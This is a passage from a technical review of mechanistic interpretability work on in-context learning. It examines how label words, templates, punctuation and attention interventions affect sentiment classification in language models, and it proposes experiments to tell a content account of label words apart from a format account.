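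This experiment never hides the label words, so it can't show that template words matter more than label words, although its results are sometimes read that way. It shows that label words do not work well without the formatting around them, as Wang and colleagues had found with compression. The figures for hiding the template alone are also doubtful, because for the Llama and Mistral models most of them are identical to those for hiding the template and the stopwords together. Gemma 3 4B scores 90.8% on SST-2 when only the template is hidden and 50.1% when both are, so stopwords could largely replace the template there.

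Content words still contribute indirectly. Averaged over datasets, Llama 33B scored 80.1% when the new text could not attend to the content words, but 70.4% when Bai and colleagues deleted them from the prompt. Only in the first case could other tokens earlier in the prompt take in information from the content words. This supports the idea that some tokens act as anchors, collecting the content of the demonstrations, but it extends that role to punctuation and template words. An experimenter who computes $S_{pq}$ in a few-shot prompt should therefore also compute it for the colons and line breaks.

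### When the examples define the rule

How much the label positions contribute also depends on whether the model already knows the task. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared two tasks in LLaMA-7B in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, an earlier version of *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In the knowledge task, the model completed pairs such as "China->Beijing". In the categorization task, it had to answer 1 for strings of at least six letters and 0 for shorter ones, a rule it could infer only from the examples. One demonstration raised accuracy on country capitals from 0 to 70%, while the string task took more than seven demonstrations to pass 80%.

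The links from the demonstrations' answers to the last token had the highest saliency in both tasks, but the scores rose from earlier to later demonstrations only in the knowledge task. The lack of such a rise in the categorization task is what one would expect if the model needs all the examples to find the boundary.

Patching showed a clearer difference between the tasks. Zheng and colleagues copied the state of the last token from a run with demonstrations into a run without useful ones. In the knowledge task, copying this one state in the middle layers was enough, and when it came from a run with three or more demonstrations, the model did about as well as with the real prompt. In the string task, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Copying the states at all the answer positions into a prompt with random answers did help in that task.

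The recovery was only partial. For strings made up of two letters, the full prompt scored 78%, the copied answer states scored 66%, and a last-token state averaged over many inputs scored 61%. In one categorization task, sorting single digits, the averaged last-token state scored higher than the answer states (62% against 60%), although Zheng and colleagues state that the answer states were better in every such task. All the results come from one model.

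Sentiment classification with the labels "positive" and "negative" is probably closer to the knowledge task, because the model already knows what the words mean. Unrelated labels make it more like the string task. In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested unrelated labels in Mistral-7B, mainly on SST-2. They identified about 5% of the attention heads as important for the answer. These heads attended to the label words in the demonstrations, particularly those that matched the new review. Switching their attention from one class's label words to the other's lowered performance by 90%, which is more direct evidence than a correlation between attention and answers. But the model could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations, so these heads may matter much less when the labels are ordinary sentiment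 words.

### Reaching a judgement and finding the word for it

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, argue that the model first works out an answer and then converts it into one of the label words. Their test combines two few-shot runs. For example, the first prompt uses the labels "positive" and "negative" and ends with a favourable review, so the model answers "positive". The second uses "cat" for favourable reviews and "dog" for unfavourable ones and ends with an unfavourable review, so the model answers "dog". They copied the last token's state from the first run into the second at one layer and let the second run continue.

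If the copied state contains a finished judgement that is not yet tied to a word, the output should change to "cat". In Gemma-7B, copying at layers 1 to 17 rarely had this effect, and the model usually kept its original answer. At layers 18 to 20, nearly all settings produced the predicted word in at least 70% of cases. From layer 21 on, the output was increasingly the first run's own label word, which shows that the state by then included the choice of word. These figures are from a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but the overall pattern also appeared for IMDb film reviews and in three other models with up to 70 billion parameters.

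The copied state might instead contain a general description of the review, which the second run then classifies from scratch. To check this, Tao and colleagues gave the two runs different tasks as well as different texts, and the copied state often still carried the first task's answer. They did this only for the sentence task, and the layers varied more, so for sentiment it is less certain that the copied state carries an answer rather than a description.

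Cho and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In Llama 3 70B, a simple classifier that compared the last token's state at layer 34 of 80 with each class's average state was right 84.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 66.2% of the time. The class was therefore easy to identify from that state long before the output, although this does not prove that the model used that information.

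This distinction matters for saliency scores because a late peak in $S_{pq}$ fits both stages. The model may be using the label words at the target to classify the review, or it may have already classified the review and only need to select the matching label word. Even in the second case, the logit difference can depend strongly on the label words, because the model has to match its classification to the right one. Repeating Tao and colleagues' swap on the same model would show whether the peak comes before or after the transition.

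### Demonstrations with reversed labels

Reversing the labels in the demonstrations makes the examples contradict the ordinary meaning of the label words. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, did this with eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts began with an instruction to classify the review "as POS or NEG", so the labels appeared in the instruction as well as in the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' templates, by contrast, never list the labels.

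On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% with the instruction alone, 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight with reversed labels. In the last case, 52.6% of its answers followed the reversed labels. Its score was about halfway between the roughly 90% expected if it had ignored the demonstrations and the roughly 10% expected if it had fully adopted their labels. The scores are averages over five random selections of demonstrations, so they don't show whether the model gave mixed answers within each selection or followed some selections and ignored others.

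Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the meaning of label words, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. With two classes, this rate is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse. The accuracies show that reversed demonstrations had a strong but incomplete effect, which was still growing as more were added. One reversed demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points on the sentiment datasets, and eight lowered it by more than 40. However, Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which smaller models struggled even with hundreds of reversed examples.

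The correct demonstrations are more relevant to ordinary use. Eight of them added only 2.1 points and left 89.8% of the answers unchanged. The label words in a few-shot prompt's demonstrations can therefore get high scores even though removing those demonstrations would change few answers. If the instruction also names the labels, its label words and those in the demonstrations need separate scores.

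### What applies without demonstrations

The anchor hypothesis's claim that label words collect information from the text before them does not apply to the review in the running prompt, because the labels come first. Moving the labels to the end would still not recreate a few-shot prompt, because both would follow the same review. In a few-shot prompt, "positive" follows a favourable review and "negative" follows an unfavourable one, so the labels' keys can reflect the contrast between the two reviews.

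The logistic-regression formula carries over to a zero-shot prompt. When the labels come first, $\beta_i$ is a fixed set of weights that depends only on the instruction and on what the model learned in training. The formula doesn't guarantee that attention to the labels predicts the answer. Learned factors would also work on a zero-shot prompt, although they need some labelled reviews. A fair test would compare them with factors on matched words like "short" and "long" and with a correction of the output.

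Bai and colleagues' results on the template apply only partly to zero-shot prompts. Prompts with and without demonstrations both include the final "Sentiment:", but some of the template's effect comes from repetition, and a zero-shot prompt contains the template only once. On SST-2, Llama 13B scored 76.8% when the same random strings replaced the template words in every demonstration, and 34.5% when the strings changed from one demonstration to the next.

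A model can use the direct route from the encoded review to the answer with or without demonstrations. Cho and colleagues' zero-shot prompts named no labels, yet Llama 3 8B averaged about 50.7% on the six datasets, where random answers would give 32.5%. The model can still use this route when the prompt names the labels, so a low $S_{pq}$ in the running prompt could mean that it is doing so, and would not by itself show that the score is faulty.

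A separate wording stage is plausible in zero-shot prompts too, but Tao and colleagues' test would need different labels. Without demonstrations, nothing in the prompt shows whether "cat" or "dog" stands for a favourable review. "Good or bad" would work because the meanings of the words make this clear. If copying a middle-layer state from the "positive or negative" prompt into the "good or bad" prompt led the model to answer "good", the list of labels would be supplying the word for a judgement already made.

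## What is known about zero-shot sentiment prompts

There seems to be no published label-to-target score for a zero-shot sentiment prompt that names its labels, although work on other questions may contain one. The high scores for answer positions in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* come from few-shot prompts. Khan and colleagues blocked attention to option names, but in a fine-tuned encoder. The remaining evidence is indirect because it comes from prompts that leave the labels out, changes to other tokens, or other tasks. It bears on two accounts of what the label words do.

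### Two accounts of the label words

On the content account, the label words help determine the model's answer. At a later token, the model compares the review with its states at "positive" and "negative", and the better match decides the answer. On the format account, the model classifies the review without using the list. The list only makes the model more likely to express the result as "positive" or "negative" instead of, say, "good" or "mixed".

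A high $S_{pq}$ fits both accounts. In a labels-first prompt, the label words can help to tell reviews apart only if later tokens use them differently for favourable and unfavourable ones. An experimenter can measure this by blocking every later token's attention to the label words, without rescaling the other weights. Let $\bar\Delta_{\text{fav}}$ and $\bar\Delta_{\text{unf}}$ be the average logit differences for favourable and unfavourable reviews. The share of the gap between them that depends on the label words is

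$$C=1-\frac{\bar\Delta^{\text{blocked}}_{\text{fav}}-\bar\Delta^{\text{blocked}}_{\text{unf}}}{\bar\Delta_{\text{fav}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{unf}}}$$

Suppose the average $\Delta$ is 3.0 for favourable reviews and −2.0 for unfavourable ones in the normal run, and 2.0 and −2.6 with the attention blocked. The gap shrinks from 5.0 to 4.6, so $C$ is 8%. The label words raise $\Delta$ by 1.0 for favourable reviews and 0.6 for unfavourable ones, and most of this sizeable effect is a constant preference for "positive".

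A large $C$ would still be ambiguous. If the model has a separate stage for wording its answer, as Tao and colleagues found in few-shot prompts, blocking the attention could shrink the gap while leaving the judgement intact. The experimenter can check for this by training a simple classifier on the target position's states from the blocked runs.

| Test on a labels-first prompt | Content account predicts | Format account predicts |
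|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the label words and measure $\Delta$ | The gap between favourable and unfavourable reviews shrinks | $P(\text{labels})$ falls, and the gap shrinks only if the model copies its answer word from the list |
| Train a classifier on the target's states from the blocked runs | It sorts reviews much worse than one trained on normal runs | It sorts them about as well |
| Delete the list from the prompt | The target's states separate the reviews less clearly | The states separate them equally well, but the model often answers with other words |
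| Replace the labels with less fitting synonyms | The model misjudges more reviews | The judgements stay the same, and only the answer words change |

The truth may be a mixture, and it may vary with the model and the label pair. The evidence below starts with the prompt most similar to the running example.

### Changing attention in a prompt that names the labels

Han and colleagues tested SST-2 with a zero-shot prompt that names both labels. Their intervention doesn't target the label words, however. It multiplies the attention weight on the first token, $a_0$, by a factor $\gamma$ and then rescales all weights so that they sum to one:

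$$a_0'=\frac{\gamma a_0}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0},\qquad a_i'=\frac{a_i}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}\quad(i\ge1)$$

If the first token has a weight of 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 1.5, every other weight is divided by 1.3. A label word's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.077 and a review word's from 0.05 to 0.038, so the label word still gets twice as much attention as the review word. The larger the first token's original weight, the larger the proportional change in the other weights.

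In the main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.2% on SST-2 without the intervention and 91.6% with it. ACT, which lowers attention to other tokens with unusually high weights, reached 85.0%. Han and colleagues used labelled examples to choose which heads to change and by how much. Scores on SST-2 improved with $\gamma$ above 1, whereas scores on a reading-comprehension dataset and a logic dataset improved with $\gamma$ below 1. Across six tasks, changing the first two thirds of the layers usually helped more than changing the last third.

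Han and colleagues suggest that models sometimes fixate on an isolated negative word in a review, and that spreading attention more evenly corrects this. But within a head, the intervention weakens the links from label words and from review words by the same factor. If the first token's value vector is short, as is common for attention sinks, the intervention mostly reduces the head's whole output. The improvement could therefore come from weakening a misleading review word, a misleading label word or a general preference for one answer. Han and colleagues compared their method with the unmodified model and two other ways of adjusting attention, so their results do not show how much a simple output correction would have achieved.

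They also found that the value of $\gamma$ that gave the highest accuracy also gave the lowest entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This is relevant to the format account, since entropy can fall when the model puts less probability on words outside the list, such as "neutral", as well as when it favours one label more clearly. Recording $\Delta$ and $P(\text{labels})$ separately would distinguish these two causes.

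The experiment shows that 73.2% understated how well this model could classify reviews, since the intervention left its trained weights unchanged. It doesn't favor either account. Han and colleagues also scaled attention to the second, third, middle and last tokens. Scaling attention to the first token gave the largest and most stable gains, but they did not choose any of these positions for containing a label. Scaling attention to "positive" and "negative" by the same factor would be a small change to their method and a much more direct test.

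### Sentiment can reach the answer without label words

Tigges and colleagues used prompts with no label words, so the model must get its answer from the review and from what it learned in training. Their experiments show in some detail how it does this.

They first looked for a sentiment direction with template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They searched for the direction $u$ that most changed the model's preference between favourable and unfavourable continuations when they swapped it between two reviews. A swap changes only one component of a state $x$, replacing it with that of the corresponding state $x'$ from a review with the opposite sentiment:

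$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\bigl((x'-x)\cdot u\bigr)\,u$$

This swap flipped 53.5% of Pythia-1.4b's answers on film-review phrases, as reported above. The test used 460 pairs of phrases with equal numbers of tokens from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. Swapping the component in a single layer also shifted the average logit difference by 47.0%, while swapping along a random direction flipped only 0.6% of the answers. These results are for the best layer, so they are slightly optimistic. Even so, a direction learned from a few adjectives in artificial sentences evidently also controls many answers about real film reviews. The direction transferred best in the middle layers, which suggests that it represents more than the sentiment of individual words.

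In another experiment, Tigges and colleagues removed the direction instead of swapping it. They gave Pythia-2.8b reviews followed by "Review Sentiment:" and kept only those that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Change to the states | Accuracy | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token, in every layer | 62% | 71% |
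| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Replace each comma's whole state with the average comma state | 81% | 17% |
| Remove random directions at every token | Changed by less than 1% | Less than 1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing it at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36%, so the commas account for nearly half of the total loss. Replacing the commas' entire states lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing this direction there, so most of what the commas contributed to the answer lay along it.

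Punctuation seems to matter more as the distance to the answer grows. In the stories about parties, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of replacing information at the full stops by the effect of replacing it in the preceding phrases. The ratio was 0.29 when nothing separated these sentences from the next part of the story, and 1.15 when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each sentence. An instruction placed after a review also adds distance, so it may make the model rely more on information stored at tokens such as full stops. The model could also store information at the label words in that instruction.

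These results establish that a model can classify reviews without label words in the prompt, as the format account requires, but not that it still works this way when the prompt lists the labels. Causal attention answers part of that question for prompts that put the list after the review. If the text before the list is the same, every review token has exactly the same state with and without the list. The commas then hold the same sentiment information in both prompts, and only later tokens can use it differently.

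If the removal experiment were repeated on a prompt with named labels, removing the direction at every token would remove sentiment from the words "positive" and "negative" as well as from the review. Removing it only at the label tokens would be more informative. The gap in $\Delta$ between favourable and unfavourable reviews would then shrink under the content account and mostly remain under the format account.

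A single direction also doesn't fully describe sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write favourable and unfavourable versions of 221 events, each in four tones and for four kinds of reader. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the representations of the two versions pointed in nearly the same direction across tones and readers, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. For a typical pair, however, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

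The remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added its tone components to Llama's states, the tone of the output changed, but 98.7% of the evaluated outputs kept the requested sentiment. So the remainder isn't simply more information about whether the text is favourable, and a direction that covers a small part of the difference can still have a large effect on classification. Their results are still a reason not to assume that removing one direction removes all sentiment. If a prompt with named labels kept some accuracy after such a removal, that accuracy could come from the review, so it would be wrong to credit it to the label words by default.

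### The review's class can be clear when the answer is wrong

The format account also assumes that a model can represent a review's sentiment correctly and still fail to express it in the right words. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. With two classes, the separability $S(u)$ is the share of reviews classified correctly by the sign of $u\cdot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the state at the target position for review $i$ and $u$ is a direction. Its maximum over all directions is $S^*$.

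Yang and colleagues prove that accuracy cannot exceed $S^*$. A middle term helps to explain why. Let $u_{\text{label}}$ be the direction from the output vector of "negative" to that of "positive", so that the sign of $u_{\text{label}}\cdot h_i$ is the sign of $\Delta$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;S(u_{\text{label}})\;\le\;S^*$$

$S(u_{\text{label}})$ is the accuracy when we compare only the two labels. If $S^*$ is 95%, two-label accuracy is 80%, and accuracy over the whole vocabulary is 30%, the model loses 15 points because the labels' output vectors don't line up with the way its states separate the reviews. It loses another 50 points because a word other than the two labels is the most likely answer.

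An invented example shows how much misalignment can reduce accuracy. Suppose each state consists of two numbers. The first is $+1$ for favourable reviews and $-1$ for unfavourable ones, so it separates them perfectly. The second, $r$, is unrelated to sentiment and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If $\Delta$ is $r$ plus 0.2 times the first number, a favourable review gets the right answer only when $r>-0.2$, which happens 60% of the time.

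Yang and colleagues studied seven models with up to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets, including SST-2. They estimated $S^*$ by training a logistic classifier on some of the states and testing it on the rest. In Llama2-70B, averaged over the datasets, separability was nearly the same with and without demonstrations, but accuracy was about 80 points higher with them. Accuracy with eight demonstrations was around 81%, so zero-shot accuracy must have been close to zero. Guessing among the labels would have scored much higher, so the zero-shot answers were mostly words outside the label set. The paper's example of a zero-shot prompt, "I like this movie. Sentiment:", doesn't list the labels to choose from.

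Yang and colleagues also found that the classes overlapped along the direction between the labels' output vectors, so comparing only the permitted labels would have recovered only part of the loss. An effective list of labels might therefore help in two ways, by raising $P(\text{labels})$ and by aligning the states with the output vectors. Neither effect requires the label words to help the model judge the review. The content account also predicts that $S^*$ itself should rise when the prompt names the labels. Estimating all three terms of the inequality for an open prompt and for the running prompt would show which of these changes occur.

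The same study offers some causal evidence about label words, mostly from few-shot prompts. Induction heads attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copy them, so at the final colon of a few-shot prompt they attend to the labels that followed the earlier colons. Disabling the top 10% of these heads cut average accuracy from 80.6% to 2.5% but left separability largely intact. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered accuracy only to 79.1%. Adding vectors made from induction heads' outputs to the zero-shot states at layer 30 substantially raised zero-shot accuracy. In these experiments, information copied from label words mostly helped the model express a class that its states already separated.

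Induction heads could behave differently in the running prompt. It contains "sentiments: positive or negative" and ends in "Sentiment:", so a head that attends to whatever followed earlier colons would attend to "positive" but not "negative". It might then raise the probability of the first label listed, whatever the review. That would give "positive" a high saliency score without helping to classify anything, which is another reason to run both orders.

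Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, found a similar difference between internal states and answers in instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on the models' internal states for SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. The best classifiers, including simple linear ones, reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers using only the last token's state. Across the study, the classifiers were up to 14% more accurate than prompting. The last token was not consistently the most informative, which fits the evidence that commas and other tokens store sentiment too.

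The comparison favours the classifiers, because they learned from thousands of labelled reviews (6,920 for SST-2) and the prompted models had at most a few. A classifier can also pick up information that the model does not use to answer. Even so, the results make it unlikely that wrong answers to zero-shot sentiment prompts mainly reflect a failure to detect sentiment. They support the format account's assumption that a model's answer can differ from its judgement, but they do not test whether label words make the two match.

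### Saliency when the prompt lists numbered labels

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, computed saliency for SST-2 prompts that name the labels. Their experiments all used demonstrations, so this is few-shot evidence. The main prompt gave the review and then asked "Is this (0) negative, or (1) positive?", and the model had to answer with the number. The saliency score is the norm of the gradient of the answer's logit.

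In GPT-JT-6B, the average score was 12.59 for tokens in the rest of the prompt and 3.09 for tokens in the review (both in thousandths), so on this measure a token outside the review mattered about four times as much as one in it. But the 12.59 average covers the label words, the numbers, the rest of the question and formatting words such as "ANSWER:". The last of these tokens is also the target position, and its input vector reaches the output directly through the residual stream, which may raise the average considerably.

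Lu and colleagues scored the answer options separately only for a dataset of common-sense questions with five options each.

| Part of the prompt | Average score per token |
|---|---|
| Background statement added to help the model | 2.56 |
| Question | 4.33 |
| Answer options | 6.37 |
| Remaining prompt tokens, such as "OUTPUT:" | 12.86 |

The options scored higher than the question but only half as high as the formatting around them. If SST-2 follows the same pattern, most of the prompt's high score there comes from formatting rather than from the words "negative" and "positive". However, GPT-JT-6B answered only 32% of these common-sense questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, so the scores come from a model that mostly failed at the task.

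Lu and colleagues then asked whether answers are more stable when saliency outside the review is high. They replaced parts of each input with generated text and calculated the model's sensitivity as the share of predictions that differed from the most common one. Across datasets and prompts, sensitivity tended to be lower when the saliency gap between prompt and input was larger (correlation −0.76). However, some of these prompts contained the sentence "The answer is 0" or its equivalent, which makes it easy for a model to ignore the input. Without them, the correlation was −0.57 and no longer statistically significant ($p=0.083$). Lu and colleagues suggest that the prompt may lead the model to recall similar tasks from training and rely less on the input, but their scores are not a direct test of this.

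The accuracy figures are better evidence of what the list does. GPT-JT-6B scored 27.3% on SST-2 when each text was followed only by its number, and 78.4% when the prompt also contained the question with the labels. A score that far below 50% suggests that many answers were neither 0 nor 1, and Lu and colleagues report that Flan-T5 models also failed to produce numbers without such instructions. This part of the improvement fits the format account. But the question also explains which number stands for which sentiment, and a review doesn't contain that information. When the labels are arbitrary codes, their meanings have to come from the list or the demonstrations. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence about prompts where the model answers with the familiar word "positive".

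### When one named sentiment determines the answer

The best evidence that a label word can contribute its meaning to the output comes from a rewriting task. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, gave models prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and measured the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good". The prompt somewhat resembles one with a demonstration, because the original text has its own label, but it contains no example of a completed rewrite.

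Nguyen and colleagues traced the computation in GPT-2 with the logit lens and with transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward network by a small number of easier-to-interpret features. They found two competing mechanisms. A few attention heads, including two in layer 10, preserve the original word and push the output towards "good". A circuit of attention heads and feed-forward networks combines "good" with the label "Negative" and pushes the output towards "bad". One feature in an early feed-forward network responds mainly to negative words and contributes from the position of the label. The requested sentiment is encoded mostly by the feed-forward networks, so attention scores capture only part of the computation.

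To change the balance, they multiplied the value vector at a chosen position by a factor $\alpha$ in selected heads. This is closely related to the saliency score. For a label at position $p$ in one head, the first-order change in an output $F$ is

$$\delta F\approx(\alpha-1)\sum_{i\ge p}A(i,p)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A(i,p)}$$

The sum covers every token that attends to the label. With $\alpha=0$, the intervention is a knockout without rescaling, and with $\alpha$ above 1, it strengthens the label's influence. Nguyen and colleagues report that intervening on key heads made rewrites succeed more often while keeping the changes to the text small.

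This makes the content account somewhat more plausible, because the model can clearly use the meaning of "Negative" to choose its next word. But the rewriting prompt specifies only one sentiment, whereas the running prompt names both, and their meanings favour opposite answers. For the list to help classify reviews, the model would have to give more weight to "positive" when the review is favourable and to "negative" when it is not, which the rewriting task doesn't require.

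The intervention would transfer easily. An experimenter could increase $\alpha$ for "positive" alone and plot the change in $\Delta$ for each review. If the change is the same for all reviews, the link adds a constant preference. If it is much larger for favourable reviews, the model selects the matching label, and the classifier test would then show whether the judgement came first.

### Saliency in a zero-shot reasoning task

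Yuan and colleagues also put their saliency scores for zero-shot reasoning to practical use, which provides a kind of test that label-word research lacks. For each question, they compared several instructions, such as "Let's think step by step" and "Don't think. Just feel.", by a weighted average of the three flows they had measured:

$$S=\operatorname{mean}_{l,h}\left(\lambda_1 I_{qp}^{(l,h)}+\lambda_2 I_{qr}^{(l,h)}+\lambda_3 I_{pr}^{(l,h)}\right),\qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=1$$

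Here $I_{qp}$ is the flow from the question to the instruction, $I_{qr}$ the flow from the question to the written reasoning, and $I_{pr}$ the flow from the instruction to the reasoning. The average covers selected layers and heads. One version of the method tries instructions in turn until the score passes a threshold. The other scores all the instructions and takes the most common answer among the highest-scoring instructions.

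The method improved accuracy on mathematics, logic and common-sense questions by 2% to 4% over the best single instruction for each task, with two Llama chat models and Qwen-14B-Chat. So the scores appear to contain some information about which prompt suits which question. In the version that takes the most common answer, part of the gain may come from combining several answers. A fair control would combine the same number of answers from randomly chosen instructions.

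The result does not favour either account of label words, because an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" contains no candidate answers. The selection method could still be tried on sentiment by varying the label pair instead of the instruction. LOADS already chooses label words without labelled data, but it picks one set for a whole dataset. To test whether $S_{pq}$ is informative about individual sentiment prompts, one could use it to choose a label pair for each review and compare the accuracy with that of a random choice.
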